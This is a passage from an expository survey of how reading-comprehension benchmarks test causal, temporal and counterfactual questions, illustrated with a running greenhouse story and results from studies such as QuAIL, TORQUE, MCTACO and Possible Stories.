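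*Towards Fine-grained Causal Reasoning and QA* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applied these three labels to 6,786 analysts' reports on American companies. Annotators marked 25,193 cause-effect pairs, and the researchers used templates to turn them into 24,486 questions, nearly all "why" or "what if". The best model chose the right label 74.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for people. Enabling was the hardest label, with an F1 of 62.6 when the text gave the enabling event first and 41.5 when it gave the effect first. In the same order, the scores were 74.0 and 79.6 for causing, and 76.3 and 64.5 for preventing. The data contain more than five times as many examples of enabling as of preventing, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the lower scores for enabling.

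The definitions may be part of the trouble. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe a cause as necessary and sufficient for its effect, and an enabling condition as sufficient but not necessary. The open door was necessary but not sufficient, because the plants would have lived if it had been shut, but leaving it open on a warm night would not have harmed them. A dose of weedkiller fits their definition of an enabling condition much better, because it is enough to kill the seedlings, but frost could also have killed them. Yet few people would say that weedkiller enables a plant to die.

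*From Cause to Effect* (Ghermi, Kalogeiton and Laptev, 2026), a study of films, uses the more familiar sense, in which an enabling event creates the conditions another event needs. It takes four types of causal link from earlier work on film scripts by Zhichao Hu and Marilyn Walker. In the greenhouse story, the frost is a physical cause of the plants' deaths and the door is an enabling one. The remark about the heater is a motivational cause, since it gives the brother a reason to go shopping. A psychological cause works by changing someone's feelings. If Lena panicked when she saw the plants and blurted out an excuse, their death was a psychological cause of what she said.

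Physical and psychological causes require different world knowledge, here about how plants respond to cold and how people respond to their own mistakes. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes physical from social causes, and it also separates two sources of doubt. Some doubt comes from missing facts. Rain makes roads slippery, for example, but how slippery depends on the surface. Other doubt arises because a cause does not always have the same effect, as with smokers who never develop lung cancer. The doubt about the seedlings' death comes mostly from missing facts, such as how cold it got and for how long. The doubt about Lena's remark is of the second kind, because plenty of people who kill their plants admit it.

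### Causes that the passage states

Schlegel and colleagues do not label a question as causal when the passage states the cause. Their example asks why men have a hands-off policy towards black women's hair. The passage gives the explanation of a man named Rock, that women spend so much time and money on it, in a sentence that begins with "because". Schlegel and colleagues contrast this with "Why did Sam stop Mom from making four sandwiches?", where the passage has "There are three of us, so we need three sandwiches." The clause with "so" explains why the family needs three sandwiches, but the reader still has to infer that Sam objected because four would be one too many.

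The rule strongly affects how much causal reasoning a benchmark seems to contain. Schlegel and colleagues found causal reasoning in 32% of their sample from MultiRC, a benchmark whose questions draw on several sentences, and in none of their samples from the other five datasets. A looser rule would also have counted questions like the one about hair. Sugawara and colleagues require an explicit causal word, so they would have labelled the hair question causal but not "Why did the seedlings die?"

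The boundary between stated and inferred causes is not sharp either. Compare four ways of telling the same event:

- The seedlings died because frost came in through the open door.
- Frost came in through the open door and killed the seedlings.
- Frost came in through the open door. By morning the seedlings were dead.
- Lena left the door open. The temperature fell below zero overnight, and in the morning the seedlings were dead.

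The version with "because" clearly falls under the rule. The one with "killed" should too, although an annotator who looked only for connectives such as "due to" and "as a result", which Cui and colleagues list, would miss it. In the version with two sentences about the frost, the reader has to infer the causal link, but almost nothing else could have killed the plants. The last version is close to the original passage, and the reader also has to infer that the cold air got indoors.

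I think the rule is right for testing whether a model can infer causes. Without it, a model could score well on causal questions by finding the word "because". But a question with a stated cause isn't necessarily easy, since in a long novel the hard part may be finding the sentence that states it.

### Why QuAIL puts causality in two places

QuAIL's mixed treatment of causality extends to its results, where the table of human scores lists it under world knowledge and the table of model scores lists it under text-based questions. Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues explain that some causal links follow from the order of events, while others need outside knowledge. That knowledge can be very basic. In their sample story about hunters, an arrow tears through flesh, and the question is "Why was there blood?" No sentence connects the arrow to the blood, so the reader has to supply the fact that such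 wounds bleed, which anyone who can follow the story knows.

Their human results suggest that people treat causal questions much like factual ones. Two volunteers answered a mixture of all nine question types, and the researchers measured how closely the volunteers' answers matched the question writers' on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest on causal questions, at 0.76, just above factual questions at 0.75. The volunteers were often unwilling to guess on questions that needed world knowledge, and agreement was 0.53 on questions about what happens next and 0.32 on questions about how long events last.

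A crude program showed the same pattern. It chose the option whose words appeared closest in the passage to the words of the question, and it answered 57.8% of causal questions and 57.5% of factual ones correctly. On each of the four types that always count as world knowledge, it scored at most 37.5%.

Evidence that causal questions require outside knowledge comes from BERT, a 2018 language model, which did better on them (67.1%) than on any other type. Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues attribute this to knowledge BERT gained from its training text. However, when a linguist reworded questions on 30 of the stories, BERT's accuracy on causal questions fell from 57% to 30%, where guessing would give 25%. Outside knowledge should still help when a question is reworded, so much of the original score probably came from surface cues. The results support classifying QuAIL's own causal questions as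 text-based, but they can't settle how to classify causal questions in general, because some require more knowledge than others.

### Causes, motives and reactions

The schemes also differ in how they separate questions about causes from questions about characters. Huang and colleagues separate motives from reactions, while *Possible Stories* puts both under character.

One CosmosQA item shows why motives are hard to separate from other causes. The narrator, whose partner's parents keep dropping off boxes of food, has cleaned out two cupboards. The question asks for the most likely reason, and the correct answer is that more food was coming and they needed room. The arrival of the food is an event that led to the cleaning, and making room is the narrator's purpose, so an annotator could label the reason as either a motive or another kind of cause.

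The category of reactions is also unclear, because Huang and colleagues include the reactions of objects as well as people. "How did the seedlings respond to the cold?" could be asking about a reaction or an effect. *Possible Stories* would classify it as causal, since seedlings are not characters.

Causal questions seem to be easier than questions about characters. In *Possible Stories*, causal questions were more common among the easy items, and character questions were more common among the hard ones. Most of the causal questions did not require the reader to imagine a changed situation, which may be the real reason they were easier. The sample was small, and the models date from 2022 or earlier.

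### Order of telling and order of causing

Stories often give an effect before its cause. The greenhouse passage could open on Saturday morning with the dead seedlings and then go back to the open door. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested whether models mistake the order in which events are told for their causal order.

Researchers had a language model invent events, linked the events into a causal chain, and had the model write the chain up as a short narrative, either from first cause to last effect or in reverse. In one reversed narrative, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a wine tasting, which had come about because of an art exhibition. They then picked ten pairs of events from each chain and asked whether one event in the pair had caused the other. People could follow the narratives, since in a sample of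 100, researchers who had not seen the chain reconstructed it correctly 98% of the time.

GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, did very well on narratives that mentioned causes before effects and clearly worse on narratives that reversed this order. On the reversed narratives, its accuracy also fell as the causal chains grew longer. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it worked examples made little difference. Its accuracy on reversed narratives matched its accuracy on the others when the experimenters asked it to write out the whole chain and then took the answers from that chain. The gain disappeared when they gave GPT-4o its own chain together with the narrative and asked again. So it could recover the right order and still answer as if the first thing mentioned were the cause.

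The same study found that models also fall back on what usually causes what. One narrative has a stressful job leading to lack of sleep, and the lack of sleep to unusual cheerfulness. Within the story the job does lead to happiness, but a model that relies on world knowledge will deny it. To test this on real sentences, the researchers built chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web:

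| Method | Link fits the model's expectations | Link contradicts them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Answer read off the extracted chain | 97.9% | 93.2% |

With the direct question, accuracy was little better than chance on links that contradicted the model's expectations. Two features of the design exaggerate this weakness. The researchers identified the surprising links by asking the model which ones were atypical, so this half of the test consists of links it was already inclined to reject. The real sentences also come from unrelated pages. In one chain, from fatigue to accidents to injury, the first sentence is about mines and factories and the second is about accidents among people aged 1 to 34, so a careful reader might doubt that these are the same accidents. The weakness remained when a model wrote connected narratives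 for the same kind of chain. Accuracy on surprising links was higher, at 67.2%, but still far below the 99.8% for expected ones.

Yamin and colleagues wrote their invented narratives so that every link was explicit and no common sense was needed. Under Schlegel and colleagues' rule, a question about two neighbouring events would therefore count as retrieval. The errors show that a 2024 model could get causal questions wrong even when the passage stated the causes outright.

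### Tests of 2026 models

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Document Layout to Causal Topology*, rebuilt difficult items from TimeQA, a set of questions about dated facts, so that the answers also depend on causes. Without help, the language models GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 51.3% and 47.4% correctly. When each model first extracted a graph of events and causes, checked it against the text, and then answered from both the graph and the text, the scores rose to 70.4% for GPT-5.4 and 68.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

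This fits the finding that writing out the chain helps, but here the text did not undo the gain. The instruction to check the graph may explain the difference, though the models and questions also differ. Every question involves both dates and causes, so a wrong answer may come from an error about time, and 51.3% does not measure causal reasoning alone.

Ghermi and colleagues come closer to isolating causes, but they use films. A model is given a clip, a starting event and a final event, and must supply the events that connect them. For one clip, it must explain how a selfie led to a groundhog being hit by a hiking stick. To score the result, a small language model answers multiple-choice questions about the missing events using only the generated chain. People who read the correct chains answered 94.2% of such questions correctly. With chains from GPT-5.4-mini, the best ready-made model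 on this measure, the small model answered 29.5% correctly for clips from feature films and 23.4% for silent animated shorts.

The models did 11 to 20 percentage points better on film clips with dialogue than on silent ones. On the clips with dialogue, a model given only text did about as well as one given the pictures. Characters who talk often explain what they are doing and why, so some questions about these clips may resemble the "why" questions that a "because" clause answers. Silent clips lack these explanations, but a model can also fail on them because it did not recognise an event on the screen.

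## Questions about time and order

A temporal question may ask which of two events came first, how long something lasted, when it happened, how often it happens, or whether it is still the case. Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues distinguished these five kinds in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (2019), which introduced MCTACO, a set of 1,893 questions about single sentences.

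| Kind | Question about the greenhouse passage | Questions in MCTACO |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Did Lena speak to her brother before or after she found the seedlings? | 370 |
| Duration | How long did her brother's trip take? | 440 |
| Typical time | At what time of day did he buy the heater? | 371 |
| Frequency | How often does Lena check on her seedlings? | 433 |
| Stationarity (whether a state lasts) | Were the seedlings still dead on Sunday? | 279 |

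Only the order question can be answered mainly from the passage. The others depend on what the reader knows about shops, gardeners and dead plants. The stationarity question is easy because dead plants stay dead, but a reader can't tell whether the door was still open at noon on Saturday. MCTACO's questions depend heavily on world knowledge because Zhou and colleagues rejected any that could be answered with a word or phrase from the sentence. They would have rejected "When did Lena find the seedlings?" because the passage gives the day and the time of day.

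Answering questions about calendar dates, such as TimeQA's, may mainly require comparing years. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that a method that improved answers to before-and-after questions helped little with questions involving specific years, and suggest that dated questions require arithmetic. Dates can also make a question too easy. Yang and colleagues, in their work on TimeQA, argue that a model can often find the answer by matching explicit dates.

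### Thirteen ways for two events to line up

"Before" and "after" are enough for events that happen in an instant, but most events take time. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen listed every way in which two stretches of time can be related. Each has a start and an end, and comparing these gives thirteen possibilities. Six of them are:

| Relation | Meaning | A and B in the greenhouse story |
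|---|---|---|
| A before B | A ends, and B starts some time later | Lena finds the seedlings; her brother is on his trip |
| A meets B | A ends at the moment B starts | The seedlings are alive; the seedlings are dead |
| A overlaps B | A starts first, and B starts before A ends and outlasts it | The door is open; the air outside is freezing |
| A starts B | Both start together, and A ends first | The brother drives into town; he is on his trip |
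| A during B | A starts after B and ends before it | He pays for the heater; he is on his trip |
| A finishes B | A starts later, and both end together | He drives home; he is on his trip |

Swapping A and B gives six more, such as "after" and "contains". The thirteenth is "equal", when both the starts and the ends coincide.

The overlap example is ambiguous in the passage. If Lena shut the door on Saturday morning while it was still freezing, the open door overlaps the frost. If the air warmed up before she shut it, the whole frost falls within the time the door was open. Either way, the answer is yes if a tester asks whether the door was open when the temperature fell below zero.

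The relations can also be combined. If the frost comes before the discovery and the discovery before the trip, the frost comes before the trip. If A meets B and B meets C, then A is before C without meeting it, because B lies between them. Some combinations leave several possibilities. If A overlaps B and B falls during C, A may overlap C, start it, or fall during it.

### Working out one order

Take the question "Did the seedlings die before or after Lena spoke to her brother?" The passage never describes the death, only the discovery, so the reader has to place it:

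1. "Friday evening", "overnight" and "Saturday morning" put the open door, the frost and the discovery in that order.
2. Lena "found her tomato seedlings dead". Nobody can find a plant dead unless it has already died, so the death comes before the discovery.
3. Frost kills tomato plants, and an effect cannot come before its cause. The death therefore comes after the temperature fell.
4. "She told her brother" has no date and no connective such as "then". Both "found" and "told" are in the simple past, and readers usually take a series of such verbs to follow the order of events. World knowledge supports this, because Lena had no loss to explain until she found the plants.
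5. The death comes before the discovery and the discovery before the conversation, so the seedlings died before Lena spoke to her brother.

The least certain step is the order of the discovery and the conversation. If the passage read "She had told her brother that the heater was failing", the past perfect would place the conversation earlier, perhaps before Friday. In the actual sentence, "had failed" places the supposed failure before the conversation but doesn't show whether it came before or after the frost. Lena may also have made up the failure, in which case it doesn't belong in the order.

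*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), a study of stories in the text used to train language models, gives annotators similar rules for deciding which of two events started first. Annotators may use connectives and logical necessity, such as the fact that a question comes before its answer. They place an event before the speech that reports it, even if the reporting verb comes first in the text. When the order would depend on world knowledge that the text does not support, they choose "too hard to tell", which seems the right label for the heater and the frost. The rule about speech works for reports of the past but not for promises. If Lena had said she would buy a heater, the purchase would come after the remark.

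### Stated order and inferred order

In *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, Schlegel and colleagues label an item temporal only if the reader must work out the order of events, just as they do with causes. In their example, the narrator takes a ball, goes "to the kitchen after going to the living room", drops the ball and goes to the garden. The question is where the ball is. The word "after" means that the narrator went to the living room first, and so was in the kitchen when the ball dropped. A reader who followed the order of mention would choose the living room, and one who took the last place in the passage would choose the garden. The difficulty lies entirely in the order of events, even though the question starts with "where" and the answer is a place.

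The same scheme does not count some questions that are plainly about order as temporal reasoning. One asks which came second, the Peace of Paris or a man's appointment as governor of Artois. The passage dates them to 1763 and 1765, so Schlegel and colleagues classify the question as arithmetic, a comparison of two numbers. This may partly explain why they concluded that temporal reasoning does not seem to arise naturally in reading benchmarks.

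People who check the questions in *TIME* (2025), a benchmark for temporal reasoning, make a related distinction by marking whether the text states the answer, lets the reader infer it, or does not contain it. Questions that look alike can therefore get different labels, but they all stay in the temporal category.

### Ordering and predicting

The "temporal events" questions that Huang and colleagues found in CosmosQA have more to do with prediction than with ordering. To answer "What did Lena do after she found the seedlings?", a reader has to order events in the story. "What might Lena do next?" calls for a guess about something outside the story, and a reader who has the whole story in the right order could still guess badly. MCTACO's order questions are often closer to the second kind, because they concern the typical order of events.

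QuAIL separates questions about the order of events from questions about what follows the end of the text. Its sample story about hunters has a roar, then a cry "soon after", then silence. One question, which Rogers and colleagues label temporal order, asks when the roar happened. The right option is "before the silence", which the reader can infer because the roar came before the cry and the cry came before the silence. A "subsequent state" question on the same story concerns a hunter named Ranur, who has just been struck in the heart by an arrow and fallen to the ground. It asks whether, after the end of the text, he is standing up, on the ground or in the sky. The reader only needs to assume that a dead man stays where he fell, so the question is as much about what remains true as about what happens next.

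### Duration

Duration questions usually depend on world knowledge. In one MCTACO item, a company chairman comments on a business deal, and the question is how long he spoke. The passage doesn't say, but half an hour and one hour count as likely answers and nine hours does not. BERT accepted both one hour and nine hours, apparently because it associated speaking with hours but not with a plausible number of them. To score an exact match on a question, a system had to judge every proposed answer correctly. The best version of BERT did this on 42.7% of questions, and a human expert on 75.8%.

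A passage can limit how long something could have lasted without stating the duration. The greenhouse door was open from Friday evening, and probably until Saturday morning, so anything from ten to sixteen hours is reasonable but two days is not. If a passage gives both clock times, the reader only has to subtract. QuAIL's duration type also includes gaps between events, and one question is whether Ranur died instantly, a month later or a year later. Those options are far apart, but a choice between one hour and two would be a matter of opinion, which may help to explain why QuAIL's volunteers agreed so little on duration.

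### Order and cause

One event can come before another without causing it, as with the open door and the frost. But if one event caused another, the reader can infer their order, because an effect cannot start before its cause. A reader who knows that the frost killed the seedlings can therefore answer "Did the seedlings die before or after the temperature fell?" An annotator who may choose only one label for this question could justify temporal, because it asks about order, or causal, because the reader infers the order from a cause.

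### Contrasting questions in TORQUE

Early reading models often ignored the words that make a question temporal. In *TORQUE*, Ning, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked a version of BERT trained on SQuAD nine questions about what happened before, during or after various events in a news passage about a landslide. Six of the model's nine answers were the landslide. It gave the same answer for what happened before a woman was trapped and for what happened while she was trapped.

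The TORQUE benchmark was built to expose models that answer questions about time without understanding words such as "before" and "after". It uses about 3,200 two-sentence extracts from news articles. Crowdworkers first marked all the events in an extract. They then wrote a question about time, marked every event that answered it, and changed the temporal wording to make new questions with different answers. The TORQUE paper illustrates the reason for these changes with the sentence "He ate his breakfast and went out." A model can answer "What happened after he ate his breakfast?" without understanding "after", because going out is the only other event. If the question has "before" instead, no event qualifies, and a model that always picks the other event gets it wrong. The workers wrote about 21,200 questions, half of them modifications of earlier ones.

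Ning and colleagues let the workers use ordinary language because Allen's relations assume that each event occupies one definite stretch of time. A bus departure that happens at ten every day occupies many, and an event that might happen, or that someone denies, may occupy none, like the heater failure if Lena invented it. In a sample of 200 questions, 94 asked about something the thirteen relations cannot directly express, such as what usually happens, what might happen, or which events started before another, regardless of when they ended.

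RoBERTa-large, one of the strongest reading models of the time, gave exactly the right set of answers to 51.1% of the test questions. One of the researchers scored 84.5% on a sample of 100 questions. Ning and colleagues also measured how often every answer in a group of contrasting questions reached an F1 of at least 80%. This happened in 34.5% of the groups for the model and 82.5% for the researcher.

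### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Kim and Hwang used contrasting questions to improve models' answers. In their method, a model writes an altered version of a question, for example with "before" in place of "after", answers it, and then weighs both answers before giving a final answer. They tested it on models from 2024, including the small Llama-3-8B. On one set of paired questions about the order of two events in a passage, the method raised Llama's accuracy from 65.4% to 75.9%. The share of groups of questions with at least one wrong answer fell from 57.6% to 32.7%. Kim and Hwang call this share inconsistency, but it also includes pairs in which a model gets the order backwards both times, so its two answers agree with each other. On MCTACO, where the answers depend more on world knowledge than on the passage, accuracy rose by only one point.

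Models also have trouble with verb forms. "Lena moved the seedlings indoors" means that she finished, while "Lena was moving the seedlings indoors" leaves open whether she did. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) reports that models were significantly less accurate on the second form, even without the surrounding story. The study suggests that models rely on frequent patterns, since the first form is much more common in stories.

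Isolated pairs of events are a much easier test than whole stories. In one part of *ChronoSense* (2025), GPT-4o scored at least 94.8% on each of nine Allen relations, including "during", "meets" and "finishes". For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues wrote 360 English narratives that place events relative to one another and rarely by date. They marked 8 to 78 events in each and labelled every pair with one of the thirteen Allen relations. They then tested five models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, which had to return the complete table of relations for a story in one response. None of the five is its maker's strongest, so the results probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

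DeepSeek did best, with 45.2% of the pairs right, but a program that always answered "before" would have scored 60.7%. Much of this gap came from formatting errors. The models often wrote one symbol too many or too few in a row of the table, and the researchers discarded those rows. When they recovered the readable parts, DeepSeek matched the program. Of the pairs that counted as answered under the original rule, DeepSeek got 75.3% right, while always answering "before" would have got 59.4% right.

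With unanswered pairs counted as wrong, DeepSeek's F1 was 0.65 for "before" and 0.56 for "after", but no model scored above 0.07 for "overlaps" or its converse. Only 2.5% of pairs in the stories partially overlap, so these scores are less certain than the others.

Flashbacks caused trouble too. The models saw each story along with a list of its events, and either the story or the list could put a later event first. When at most one of them did, DeepSeek was right on at least 90.9% of the before-and-after pairs it answered. When both did, its accuracy fell to 73.9%, and GPT-6-Luna's was 71.1%. Gemini seems to have relied on the list's order. Its accuracy was 37.5% or lower whenever the list put the later event first, even if the story told the events in their true order. GPT-4o had similar trouble with stories that tell effects before causes, but here the models only had to order the events,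 not explain them.

Sakhawat and colleagues also checked whether the models failed to combine relations that they had already got right. For events at least two sentences apart, this could explain only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors and at most 2.8% of any other model's. Usually the model had also misread, or failed to label, the relations that implied the right answer. DeepSeek contradicted itself, for example by putting A before B and also B before A, in only 0.3% of the pairs it answered in both orders, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Stories with more events were harder, but text length made no significant difference after controlling for the number of events.

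The study has no human scores for comparison, and some of its answer keys are faulty. In 32 stories the researchers' labels break Allen's rules, always because A is labelled as meeting C when A meets B and B meets C. Leaving out these stories did not change the ranking of the models.

Stronger models also have trouble putting events in order. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tests GPT-5, Claude and other models on documents whose content changes over time. With the documents in the prompt, the best score was 91.88% on multiple-choice questions about time but 66.73% on sorting events. Some of that gap may come from the format, since even four events can be ordered in 24 ways, while a multiple-choice question has only a few options. When a search system selected passages for the models instead, the best sorting score dropped to 31.42% because the search missed parts of the timeline.

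## Counterfactual and conditional questions

Causal and temporal questions are mostly about what happened in the passage. A conditional question asks what follows from an "if". "Would the seedlings have lived if Lena had shut the door?" is a counterfactual question because, in the passage, she left the door open. Researchers also use "counterfactual" for two other kinds of test, in which the passage changes and the question need not contain an "if". A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

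### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual question supposes something contrary to the passage without changing its text. Huang and colleagues illustrate CosmosQA with a passage about a hospital patient who walks through her unit without being stopped, takes the lift to the top floor and jumps to her death. The question asks what would have happened if the staff had been doing their job properly. The right answer is that they would have stopped her before she took the lift, and she would have lived. In two of the wrong options, the staff accompany her to the lift or help her get there faster. Those would be good guesses about an ordinary patient, so to reject them a reader needs the passage, which mentions an earlier suicide attempt.

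An altered-fact passage contradicts common knowledge, but the question about it is ordinary. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) took about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions and used a language model to write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer to each. One passage supports the claim that wood is magnetic, and a model gets the item right by choosing "magnetic". The passage must not mention that wood floats, since that would support a second option.

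A contrast set consists of test items edited slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) made contrast sets for ten datasets, including DROP, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items. Their paper, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommends that benchmark makers edit their own test items in this way. TORQUE's questions that replace "after" with "before" follow the same principle. Researchers sometimes call writing such variants "counterfactual generation", but Cui and colleagues point out that some of this work produces fake examples to trip up a model, not counterfactuals in the causal sense.

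The greenhouse passage can serve for all three:

| Test | What changes | Question | Right answer | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual question | Nothing in the passage | Would the seedlings have lived if Lena had shut the door? | Probably | Work out what follows from a change |
| Altered-fact passage | A new sentence: tomato seedlings thrive in frost and die in warm air | Which is better for tomato seedlings, frost or warm air? | Frost | Follow the passage against its own knowledge |
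| Contrast set | The passage now begins "On Friday evening Lena shut the greenhouse door" | What probably killed the seedlings? | The failure of the heater | Notice a small edit and change its answer |

Answering the counterfactual question requires knowing that frost kills tomato plants, but that knowledge makes the altered-fact passage harder. A model that always relies on its own knowledge would therefore score well on the first test and poorly on the second.

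The door is shut in two of the rows, but the answers differ. In the counterfactual question, the reader can set aside the fact that the seedlings died and conclude that they would probably have survived. In the edited passage, their death is a fixed fact, so Lena's remark about the heater becomes the best explanation available.

### Conditions that add and conditions that contradict

Some "if" clauses contain a hypothetical condition, which adds something the passage leaves open, as in "If the heater was working all night, why did Lena blame it?" A counterfactual condition contradicts the passage. Readers can tell the two apart by adding the condition to the passage as a sentence. "The heater worked all night" fits because Lena may have been lying, but "Lena shut the door on Friday evening" fits only if the first sentence is removed.

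A hypothetical question adds a sentence to the passage, and the reader can then answer it like an ordinary question about the longer passage. A counterfactual question requires the reader to remove a fact and decide which other facts no longer hold.

The hospital question is counterfactual because it relies on the inference that the patient could not have walked through the unit unimpeded if the staff had been doing their job. The passage does not describe what the staff did or failed to do.

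Researchers rarely separate the two kinds of condition, and the CosmosQA instructions put both under "counterfactuals". *Back to the Future* (2020), a study of story rewriting, defines counterfactual reasoning as inferring alternative past events that a changed condition could have produced. *Possible Stories* uses the same term for reasoning about hypothetical events, and defines its "condition" type as counterfactual conditions that the question introduces. Several of its published examples fail the test of the extra sentence:

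| Story | Condition in the question | Published label | Contradicts the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel has waited half an hour at a drive-through, and the staff apologise before he can shout at them | His mind was soon on something entirely different | Condition | No, it concerns the time after the story ends |
| The same | He was soon pleased | Character | No, for the same reason |
| Lydia's CD skips on her old player | She has realised that nobody can fix the player | Condition | No, the story leaves this open |
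| Billy wonders what a turtle dove is | It was the worst Christmas of his life | Condition | No |
| The same | He pictured a turtle with wings | Fictional | No |

All five conditions are hypothetical. They rule out some of the endings offered but contradict nothing in the story. The format makes this almost unavoidable, because the right ending has to fit both the story and the condition, and no ending could do so if the two contradicted each other. The new endings do contradict the story's original ending, but a reader who sees four options side by side cannot tell which is the original. The claim in *Possible Stories* that most of its questions need counterfactual reasoning is therefore mainly about hypothetical conditions.

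The two questions about Darrel have the same form but are labelled differently. Both state what was on his mind soon afterwards and ask what must have happened. The only difference is that one says he was pleased, which is an emotion and so belongs to the character type.

A condition is of the fictional type if it is impossible in the real world, whether or not it contradicts the passage. Lena could have shut the door, so that condition is not fictional, even though in the story she left it open. A condition that the seedlings could talk is fictional, even though no sentence in the passage rules it out.

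The published examples do not fit the definition very well. A winged turtle is impossible but easy to picture, and Billy's mistake about the song is the kind a child would make. Another example of the type, "How does Dylan get home?", contains no condition, so the impossible element must lie in the story or the endings. A condition that really is fictional can also be very easy to reason about. For example, if the seedlings could talk, they could tell the brother that the door was open all night, and everything else in the story would stay the same.

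### What a reader has to hold fixed

The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals comes from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If P had happened, Q would have happened" is true if, among the worlds where P happens, Q happens in those most like the actual world. For a question about a story, the story takes the place of the actual world. The necessity test for causes relies on the same comparison, and Lewis built a theory of causation on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

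"Most like" cannot simply mean sharing the most facts. Suppose the heater worked all night in the story, and compare two worlds in which Lena shuts the door. In the first, the seedlings live, Lena has nothing to explain, and her brother stays at home. In the second, the heater happens to fail that night and the seedlings die anyway. Lena finds them and talks to her brother, and he drives into town, just as in the story. The second world shares far more events with the story, but readers would not conclude that the seedlings would have died if Lena had shut the door.

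The philosopher Kit Fine raised an objection of this kind in 1975. Lewis replied that closeness depends on the laws of nature holding and on the two worlds being exactly alike for as long as possible, while a rough match in later events counts for little or nothing. Kment, in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, gives counterexamples to Lewis's ranking and proposes that a shared fact brings two worlds closer only if it has the same explanation in both. The seedlings die both in the story and in the world with the failed heater, but for different reasons, so on this proposal their death does not bring the two worlds closer.

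For a reader of stories, this comes down to three instructions:

1. Keep everything that happened before the change. Lena has a greenhouse with tomato seedlings in it, and a heater in whatever state it was in.
2. Make the change as small as the condition allows. Lena shuts the door, and does nothing else differently.
3. Keep later events that do not depend on the change, and let the rest go. The frost still comes. The cold air no longer gets in, so the death, the discovery, the remark and the trip into town all go.

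Two careful readers can follow these instructions and still disagree if they have different ideas of what happened in the story. A reader who thinks Lena lied about the heater failing will conclude that shutting the door would have saved the plants, while one who believes her will doubt it. A condition can also be too vague to specify one change. "If Lena had been more careful" could mean that she shut the door, checked the heater or took the seedlings indoors.

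Readers may also differ over which facts to keep. In an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine (1960), Julius Caesar commands in the Korean War. One person may keep Caesar's ruthlessness, give him modern knowledge, and say he would have used the atom bomb. Another may keep his knowledge as it was and say he would have used catapults. The "if" clause fits both answers, so a tester has to make clear in the question or the passage which to assume.

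The account also matters for the answer options. Suppose the question is whether the seedlings would have lived if Lena had left the door half open. They might live in some of the closest worlds and die in others. Lewis allowed such ties, and on his version neither "they would have lived" nor "they would have died" is true. Stalnaker assumed a single closest world, so one of the two answers has to be right even if nobody can tell which. A yes/no question fits Stalnaker's version, while an option such as QuAIL's "not enough information" leaves room for Lewis's.

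### How *Possible Stories* makes the condition matter

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, one option is often more plausible than the rest regardless of the question. *Possible Stories* avoids this by using the same four story endings as the options for several questions. It takes its stories from ROCStories, a crowdsourced collection, and adds three new endings to each, chosen from six to eight that crowdworkers wrote.

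The researchers tried six sets of endings for each of ten stories, from the most similar to the most varied, and settled on the second most varied as a compromise. If the endings are too alike, nobody can write a question that only one of them answers, but if they are too different, a model may find the right one by its similarity to the story.

Two workers then each wrote two questions for every story, and each worker's two questions had to have different right answers. Three other people answered each question, and the researchers kept it only if most of them chose the ending its writer intended. They dropped 13.8% of the questions, about half of them because more than one ending seemed right. This left 4,533 questions on 1,313 stories.

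In one story, Jan opens a door to find out why her brothers have been sneaking around the garden. Each of its four questions leads to a different ending:

| What the question supposes or asks | Ending that fits |
|---|---|
| Jan smelled something pleasant and felt fresh air | The brothers had moved plants from the garden into their room |
| Jan still had no idea what they were up to | The door slammed in her face, because cameras had alerted them |
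| Jan is severely afraid of spiders; what would be most unpleasant for her? | She found jars of spiders in the closet |
| Which ending is least likely in reality? | An alien peeked out of a corner |

A model that always picks the most likely ending to Jan's story can get at most one of these questions right. Results from 2022 show that models need to see the question to answer correctly. DeBERTa-large, the strongest model in the study, was trained on school exam questions but not on this benchmark. It answered 60.2% correctly with the question and 21.8% without it, compared with 25% for guessing.

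The story mattered far less, since DeBERTa-large still scored 58.1% without it. For example, if the condition is that it was the worst Christmas of Billy's life, the ending in which he finds his mother dead is the obvious choice even without the story. One question writer told the researchers that it was practically impossible to write questions nobody could answer without the passage. A model therefore has to use the condition, but seldom has to combine it with the story.

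Before training on the benchmark's questions, DeBERTa-large answered every question about a story correctly for 19.9% of the stories, while people did so for 76.5%. After that training, it answered 92.1% of individual questions correctly, nearly matching people's 92.5%.

### Earlier tests: processes and rewritten stories

*WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) contains "what if" questions about natural processes. One paragraph explains how wind makes waves, which hit the rocks on a beach and wear them down. The questions ask whether some change would result in more erosion. The answer is "correct" for stormy weather, "opposite" for a lack of wind, which would reduce erosion, and "no effect" for more wildfires.

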